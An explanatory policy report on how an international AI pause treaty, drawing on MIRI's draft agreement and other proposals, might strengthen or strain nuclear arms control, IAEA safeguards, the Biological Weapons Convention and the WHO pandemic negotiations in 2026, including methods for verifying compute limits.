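# How an International AI Pause Regime Would Affect Nuclear and Biosecurity Governance

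## What an AI pause regime would consist of

An AI pause regime consists of an international agreement to halt or cap the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the bodies that verify and enforce that agreement. Researchers and campaigners have published several designs since 2023, and these borrow freely from treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system.

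An AI regime would work alongside these institutions and call on some of the same diplomats, inspectors and intelligence services. It could strengthen nuclear and biological governance or divert resources from it. The effect of one international regime on another, whether good or bad, is called spillover.

An AI pause regime could help nuclear and biosecurity governance if inspectors shared tools, and rivals who had managed to agree about AI might find it easier to agree about warheads. It could also weaken nuclear and biological bodies by competing with them for a limited supply of arms control specialists and governments' limited willingness to make demanding agreements. Whether the regime helps or harms may depend on where the AI body sits, who pays for it, and which other disputes governments tie to it.

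No researcher appears to have studied this spillover directly. The closest work is on a narrower subject, the addition of AI to the agenda of nuclear talks. Rand (2024) wrote *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* after a meeting in Geneva where governments prepared for the next NPT review. Supporters of more discussion on AI described it there as a catalyst, because states with opposed nuclear policies had a common interest in the subject and could start to cooperate. Rand, a nuclear policy researcher at Stanford, feared that it would instead make cooperation harder. The nuclear forums were already close to deadlock, and a large new subject could divert attention from older issues or become one more thing for states to bargain over.

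She advised holding the AI talks in a separate forum, with technical experts present, and limiting them to narrow technical topics such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification. She is therefore among those who think the outcome depends on design. She concedes that her model for such a forum, the group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, had still not agreed on definitions. A separate forum may therefore protect the nuclear talks but make little progress on AI.

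Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), published on the eve of a US-China summit in May, makes a more recent case for the hopeful view. China had refused to discuss the size of its arsenal. The paper argues that if either government shared its assessment of the dangers of military AI and let the other correct it, this could be a first step towards a dialogue on strategic stability. The supporting evidence is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. That statement showed that agreement was possible, but it created no inspectors and required little of either side, so it is weak support for hopes about a treaty that would create inspectors and require much more of both governments.

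### A worked example: the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

How much a pause regime would share with older institutions, or take from them, depends on its provisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest drafts, with fifteen articles and commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They define artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

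The central limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 2025 frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. Nobody can recall models whose files are already public, so the draft instead limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

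Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead under supervision. The developer must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and may use only techniques on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both consent in writing, so a laboratory in France or India would need permission from both the United States and China. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities rather than training compute, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

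A limit on operations can be enforced only if the machines that perform them are controlled, so the draft requires any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. If each chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves half of it in practice, 16 chips perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week but needs about two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues repeat the calculation for other cluster sizes and estimate how soon authorities could register the clusters.

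| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. Large sites are the easiest to find because they show up in satellite images and electricity records. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be very hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million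 H100s into China.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those chips require. Under the draft, monitors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and sales to countries outside the agreement would be refused by default.

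The draft allows existing models to keep running, so inspectors inside the facilities would need to distinguish this from training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Slow cables between the chips would also help, since training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. Hardware that reports its own use would eventually reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a version that could resist a capable state, so inspectors would have to be on site continuously at first. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

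The most contentious part is the limit on research. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a 243-fold reduction, a model that once required 10^24 FLOP would require about 4 × 10^21, which is below the reporting threshold. The draft therefore prohibits or controls research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on methods that spread a training run over many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. By the draft's estimate, the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. Monitoring research would still be much harder than counting chips, because a promising idea may need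 only a few people and ordinary computers.

An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the regime by consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body with a director-general and technical divisions receives declarations, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the thresholds. Any council member can veto those changes. A government that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place another party has not declared. If the council approves, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Because approval must be unanimous, either founding member could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries' separate intelligence efforts partly make up for this, since the draft protects them and gives them all the technical body's information. Penalties begin with sanctions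 and extend, as a last resort, to military strikes on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they sketch how it might grow. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures about their AI hardware. Secure communication lines would follow, along with confidential annual reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments would then negotiate binding limits and test the verification methods on each other before other states joined a formal treaty. This sequence is hypothetical, but it matters for spillover into nuclear and biosecurity governance because it would spread the demand for staff over years. The first stages would need some diplomats and analysts, and large numbers of inspectors would be needed only later, if at all.

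### Looser versions

A pause regime could be much lighter. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on training compute, signed by NATO's members and China, and asks how it should end. He reviewed eight earlier treaties or treaty families, including the NPT and the BWC, and found none that named the conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. The treaties mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied state may withdraw.

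Finke recommends a cap that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The signatories would then have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. Finke prefers this to fixing the conditions at the outset because nobody yet knows what adequate safety would look like.

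A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. This is meant to let signatories react if an outsider starts to catch up. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. The BWC requires three months' notice and does not require the state to surrender anything.

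Finke says a compute cap alone does not pause AI, since better data and algorithms would keep improving what developers can do within it. If the threefold yearly trend held under his cap, the same amount of training compute would be 243 times as effective by the end of the five years. This lighter design spares governments from policing research, but it limits AI progress less.

The measures that the companies themselves have proposed are lighter still. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers publicly committed to slow down, as Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for the industry to pace its work. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) lists his three steps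 as outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Governments had meanwhile begun to talk, and Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) placed the subject at the top of the two presidents' agenda.

The companies have since gone a little further. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that on 30 November Amodei postponed the main training stage of Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller research runs continued. He also asked for a federal law that would require testing by public agencies or licensed independent bodies and let a regulator block dangerous releases. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence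 could exceed human ability. In the same month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the document lacked enforcement power.

A company delaying its own model or submitting to a national regulator does not amount to a pause regime, because neither step requires a treaty or international inspections. These steps would have almost no effect on the IAEA or the BWC, apart from taking up the attention of the leaders involved. Most of the spillover, in either direction, would come from binding international limits and the staff needed to verify them.

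A narrower agreement would fall largely within biological governance. CEPA, a Washington think tank, has considered a political commitment by governments not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, as a supplement to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). This would not require counting chips, but it would need the personal backing of the presidents of China, Russia and the United States, whose attention is scarce. CEPA thinks that backing is unlikely for now.

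### What governments would have to supply

Governments would first have to negotiate any binding version. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent talks. The MIRI draft leaves the hardest definitions, including what counts as an AI chip, to unwritten annexes. It also needs a special arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Finke's text is simpler but commits its signatories to a second negotiation within five years.

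An AI body on the MIRI model would also need inspectors stationed permanently at its declared sites, others at each supervised training run, and teams ready for challenge inspections. For comparison, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Few people today have done such work on computer hardware. Scher and colleagues advise governments to look for experts in adjacent fields who could move into AI. Nuclear and chemical inspectors are obvious candidates.

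The cost is harder to estimate. The draft does not set a regular budget for the technical body, but it requires the members of the Executive Council, initially only two states, to fund it. National governments would have other costs, as they might have to buy chips from their owners, pay to move them or compensate firms for lost property. Finke's cap would be cheaper if governments accepted light verification, but he leaves verification mostly to other authors.

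States would also have to share intelligence, or at least the conclusions they draw from it. The technical body would have no satellites or agents of its own and would depend on what its members chose to share. Their intelligence agencies already watch for secret enrichment plants and weapons laboratories. The IAEA has relied on these agencies, for example when states supplied evidence about undeclared nuclear work in Iran.

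Governments would need to ratify the treaty, giving the formal national approval that makes it binding, and then pass laws to apply it to private firms. The MIRI draft calls for an agency in every country to police restricted research. Enforcement abroad would require export controls and sanctions that stay in place for many years, often against states that already face them over nuclear programmes.

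As of December 2026 no such regime exists, so evidence on how these demands would affect nuclear and biosecurity institutions has to come from older treaties. Much of the existing research already uses those treaties to draw lessons for AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) does this through case studies of security agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), another pause design, treats the NPT with the IAEA, and the CWC with the OPCW, as the strongest precedents for a regime with enforceable duties and inspections. Far less research examines how an AI treaty would affect those institutions.

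*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects several objections to the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI": the technology moves faster than institutions can respond, private actors play a leading part in it, and governments do not share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The objection about private actors matters least for spillover, since the CWC already covers commercial chemical plants through national law. Speed is a bigger problem because older treaties show how institutions compete and cooperate over decades, while an AI regime might have to hire inspectors and secure funding in a year or two, leaving much less time to train replacements for the people it hires.

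## The condition of nuclear and biological agreements in 2026

Most of the institutions that an AI regime might help or harm were already in trouble in 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February. In May, NPT members failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a review of the treaty. Negotiations on biological weapons and on pandemics were both behind schedule. Routine inspections of civilian nuclear material continued, so analysts estimating spillover need to treat them differently from the stalled negotiations.

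### The NPT bargain and its inspectors

Under the NPT, five members count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty also commits its members to "pursue negotiations" on ending the arms race. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) applies this duty to the United States, Russia and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

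A member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, records every transfer, and reports these records to the agency. Inspectors compare the records with what they count and measure on site, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium) early enough for other governments to react.

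A state's accounts of its nuclear material reveal little about a plant it never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If inspectors find a serious breach, the agency's Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council. The board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and American and Israeli forces have attacked Iranian sites that were under safeguards.

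Nobody inspects the weapons of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Foreign inspectors have checked Russian and American arsenals only under separate treaties between the two countries.

### The review conference of May 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review how well they are carrying out the treaty and to agree on further steps. The latest conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, after four weeks of debate among diplomats from 130 states. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the trouble to the opening day, when the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. The argument later centered on one paragraph of an eight-page draft, which said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats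 insisted on keeping it. Iran refused and also objected that the draft had dropped an earlier version's condemnation of the attacks on its facilities.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward for adoption. He said he had seen that there was no consensus and wanted to stay neutral, so no state had blocked it. Before the conference, he had warned that the treaty might lose its credibility after another failure. Afterwards, he called the result disastrous.

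The two previous conferences also ended without a document. In 2015 the United States opposed a proposed meeting on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that a single regional dispute deadlocked the whole meeting each time, and concludes that review conferences cannot ignore such disputes but should not focus on them.

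If Goodman is right, a future conference could succeed with a better-managed agenda. Viet's account is less encouraging, because he said delegates had difficulties with more than one section of the draft. Six months later, Khotcholava's review for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026), still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the NPT bargain. Regional disputes explain how each conference ended, but the dispute was different each time, which suggests that members had little underlying agreement to protect.

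The IAEA's daily work does not depend on the NPT review conferences. Safeguards agreements bind states whether or not diplomats adopt a final document, and inspections continued after the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to produce one. The damage from these failures is likely to be gradual. States without nuclear weapons may become less willing to accept stricter inspections if they see the nuclear powers doing little in return.

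### What ended with New START

Agreements between Washington and Moscow had limited the two largest nuclear arsenals since 1972. The last of them was New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. It also required both countries to exchange information about their forces and admit each other's inspectors.

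The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but much of it had stopped working earlier. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that the two countries had signed their arms treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares* (2026). The exchange of information then broke down. The expiry itself removed the legal limit on the number of weapons.

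Under older arrangements, the United States and Russia still notify each other before launching certain missiles and keep nuclear risk reduction centres open around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used the link between these centres to reassure the Kremlin that their heightened defences were not aimed at Russia. China has a launch notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States, although it voluntarily notified Washington of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations counts barely any risk reduction agreements between Beijing and Washington, which is a poor starting point for a pause regime centred on those two governments.

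### Nuclear talks since the expiry

Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called the idea good, but his government had not replied by late February, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). His administration wanted a new treaty that included China. American and Russian negotiators discussed the matter in Abu Dhabi as New START expired, and the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks quickly. They met again in Geneva on 23 February, and the Americans planned a similar meeting with Chinese officials the next day.

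These contacts did not lead to a negotiation. By August, six months after the expiry, Washington was still refusing to discuss extending the limits, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and warned that any negotiation would be long and highly technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

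AI diplomacy moved a little faster that month, when President Xi visited Washington and agreed with Trump to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump also called for three-way nuclear arms talks with Russia and China, as Kommersant's *Трамп выступил за переговоры России, Китая и США по вооружениям* reported, but the visit produced none. The channel, like the 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions, requires little of either government, so it is equally weak evidence that talks on AI could lead to an arms treaty.

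Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for the first leaders' talks on nuclear arms control since the expiry. A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The leaders' declaration, reproduced in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), contains no such commitment. Its four points cover United Nations reform, oil supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

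The declaration set no date or format for the dialogue. The following day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that he saw no grounds to expect negotiations soon. He added that a future agreement would have to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. Trump told Reuters that limits would be hard to achieve, but that he would keep raising the subject (*Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, 2026). On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the work but had not yet scheduled three-way consultations (Life.ru, *Ушаков*).

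China's position is the main obstacle. It has more than 600 warheads, against over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and insists that they make deep cuts before it accepts limits. But its arsenal is growing quickly. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Trump has predicted that China will catch up within ten years (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). American and Chinese officials held arms control consultations in November 2023, but they made little progress, and China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

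The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks modest steps are still possible. The three countries could agree to notify one another of missile launches, and China could open a risk reduction centre of its own. Beijing might also accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since China is unlikely to reach that number even if it loads every launcher it has. However, nobody would verify this limit, so it could become unstable.

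### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the BWC may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. They also may not make weapons to deliver them. Whether an activity is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may grow the same anthrax culture to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The older Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using such weapons in war.

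Inspectors would struggle to tell whether a biological laboratory's work was intended for weapons. At a nuclear plant, they can measure the plutonium and look for a shortfall, but a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, and equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not create an inspectorate, and talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001. Members are supposed to file yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and programmes, called confidence-building measures, but no international body checks them on site.

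CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than many commentators feared. This is hard to prove, since governments may also have avoided these weapons because they were unreliable in battle. The Soviet Union, a founding member, ran a large secret programme for years after it joined.

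In 2022 a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. The United Nations statement *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention's Ninth Review Conference* called the agreement "a glimmer of hope" in a bleak period. The group's seven topics are compliance and verification, scientific developments, transparency, national laws, help for a state under attack, international cooperation, and the convention's organisation and finances. The conference also asked the group to recommend how to establish two permanent mechanisms, one to review advances in science and technology and another to help poorer members benefit from peaceful biology. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation.

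The working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention held its ninth session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. Delegates were working on a draft report that marked passages agreed in formal session in green and those agreed only in private consultations in yellow. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, hoped to win formal agreement on the yellow passages quickly. But on the first day, several delegations publicly objected to wording they had accepted in private. Meyer adjourned early and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

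The pace improved on the second day, and on the third the chair divided the remaining disputes among small groups. By the end of the session, the convention's secretariat counted 93.5 per cent of the text as green or yellow. Agreement may be further off than that figure suggests, because all of the text remains provisional until members adopt the whole report, and the unfinished passages contain some of the oldest disputes. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences for biological goods, while exporting countries want to keep those decisions to themselves. Delegates also disagreed about who may give money to a fund for poorer members. The United States objected to wording that would allow donors other than member states, such as the European Union, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU did not. The chair set aside two further disputes,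 about the use of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting of members. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

Even if the talks succeeded completely, the BWC would still have no inspectors. The draft provides for another working group to discuss verification, and in August delegates were still arguing over what the group could discuss and whether any arrangements could be legally binding. The mechanism for reviewing science is closer to completion. Delegates agreed that its review group should report to members every year, which would give the convention the standing source of technical advice it now lacks.

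Meyer opened the session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. The side events listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, included a briefing on AI and biological risk by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. These risks give negotiators a reason to finish negotiating, since the new science mechanism could examine them.

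The tenth and last session before the group's mandate ends is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. A review conference in 2027 would then consider the group's report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Many governments would probably not pay for another four years of talks that might produce nothing. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether they could make better progress through the Geneva Protocol, which covers investigations of alleged use but not sharing the benefits of biology.

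### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Organization (WHO) works on outbreaks of any origin, so its rules matter for deliberate releases as well as natural outbreaks. In May 2025, its member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement to prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics better than they had during COVID-19. They left an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

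Countries cannot sign and ratify the Pandemic Agreement until its PABS annex is finished. Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026 and asked for up to another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, they confirmed May 2027 as the target (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

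The central dispute is over what countries get in return for sharing pathogen samples. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries reply that nobody could then trace which company had used a sequence, so the company could not be made to share the resulting vaccine. The African group has proposed that samples and data stay with the countries or regions that supply them. Before using them, a manufacturer would need an access agreement with the supplier and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, also reports the counter-argument that manufacturers may obtain the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate responded that countries share faster when they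 can see what they will get in return.

Progress has been slow but has not stopped. At the September round, delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegates saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to the developing countries' case. In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who had helped conclude the main agreement, was about to join the talks' leadership.

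### How much an AI regime could change

Diverting attention to an AI treaty would do less harm to institutions that have already stalled. No talks on a successor to New START are scheduled, and American and Russian inspections stopped in 2020, so an AI treaty and its inspectorate could hardly disrupt either. The disputes also suggest that a lack of attention is often not the obstacle. Three presidents discussed nuclear weapons in person in November, and China still wanted the other two countries to disarm first. The NPT conference lasted four weeks and failed largely over one paragraph about Iran, so extra diplomats would probably not have saved it.

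The BWC is more exposed because it is weak and its members are close to a result. When the August session split into small groups, some delegations could not follow them all because they had only one person available most of the time. If a foreign ministry also assigned its one specialist to AI negotiations, it might miss the meetings where others settled the final wording. With consensus rules and a few days left, a small loss of staff time could matter more than a much larger one would at the IAEA. The pandemic annex is vulnerable for a similar reason, because its negotiators hope to finish by May 2027, and governments might open AI talks in the same months.

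The IAEA has a working safeguards inspectorate, so it has more to lose than a forum that produces only draft documents. If an AI body took some of its staff or budget, the IAEA could keep inspecting, but less thoroughly.

A low baseline also leaves more room for improvement. The United States and China have almost no arrangements for reducing nuclear risk. The sequence that Scher and colleagues sketch for AI would begin with limited disclosures and secure communication lines between the two governments. If officials could also use those lines in a nuclear crisis, even a modest AI agreement would provide something that years of nuclear diplomacy have not. China would have to consent to this use. It suspended the earlier consultations because of disagreements over Taiwan, so it might easily withdraw its consent here too.

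AI diplomacy cannot simply be blamed for failures that came before any AI treaty. The BWC protocol collapsed in 2001, the current run of failed NPT conferences began in 2015, and the pandemic negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026. Leaders spent some time on AI during 2026, but the diplomats involved in these failures mostly cited Iran, Ukraine, export controls and access to vaccines. A fair assessment of a future AI regime would therefore compare it with continued deadlock. If governments miss the May 2027 date for the pandemic annex while they are also negotiating about AI, the overlap alone will be weak evidence that the AI talks caused the delay. Stronger evidence would be that delegations had lost staff or meeting time to those talks.

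## Verification tools that could be shared

An AI pause regime would have to pay for new verification tools, and inspectors in other fields might be able to use some of them. Nuclear inspectors would probably gain more than biological ones, because AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. A biological weapon can begin with a few cells and ordinary laboratory equipment.

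Many of the tools still exist only as designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most of the methods it reviews would need years of research, although inspectors with enough physical access could often work without the missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) judges that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

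### Counting chips and watching data centres

An inventory of AI chips would begin with chipmakers' sales records and owners' declarations. Inspectors would then visit data centres to count how many chips a country had and where, but they would miss any that smugglers had moved before the count began. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a covert developer could link many small sites.

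Future chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send messages to a chip, which would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals cannot travel faster than the speed of light, *c*, so a reply that takes *t* seconds shows that the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server. A reply within one millisecond would place it within 150 kilometres. But if someone extracted the key, a device at the declared site could answer for a chip somewhere else.

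Seals and cameras, which the IAEA already uses, would show whether anyone had moved or opened equipment in a data centre. They would be less informative there than in a nuclear facility. They cannot show what a chip is computing, so an operator could break the agreement without moving or opening anything.

Satellite images and electricity records help to find large data centres but reveal little about the computing done inside. Inspectors on site could measure the power use of individual chips, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify banned training this way if a government tried to disguise it. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, since inspectors could run known tasks and record their power use for comparison.

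Inspectors inside the building could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside. The slow link would hinder training a model across several groups, because the groups would have to keep exchanging large updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days at one megabyte a second. The same link could still carry text for thousands of users.

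Better compression of the updates would weaken this limit. The limit also would not stop training inside a single group. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft, 128 chips could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three months, so the method would suit a higher cap better.

Another approach is to account for all of the chips' running time. The operator logs every job, inspectors check part of the log, and the operator then shows that too little unverified time remains for a banned training run. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips perform about 3 × 10^25 operations a year. A run of 10^24 operations would use roughly 3 per cent of that, so the operator would have to account for the other 97 per cent.

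Inspectors could rerun logged jobs chosen at random. If 3 per cent of equally large jobs were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 100 reruns would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.97^100). A run of 10^22 operations, the smallest that the MIRI draft regulates, would use only about 0.03 per cent of the year's computing, so finding it with the same confidence would take more than 9,000 reruns. The IAEA uses similar statistics to decide how many containers of nuclear material to measure, so its staff would be familiar with this part of the work.

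Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what no instrument measures, including a project's purpose and the location of undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989, gave Britain accurate information about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. But employers can intimidate witnesses, and witnesses can lie. An Iraqi defector later invented a story about mobile weapons laboratories, which the United States presented to the UN Security Council before the 2003 invasion.

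### Confirming a claim without revealing secrets

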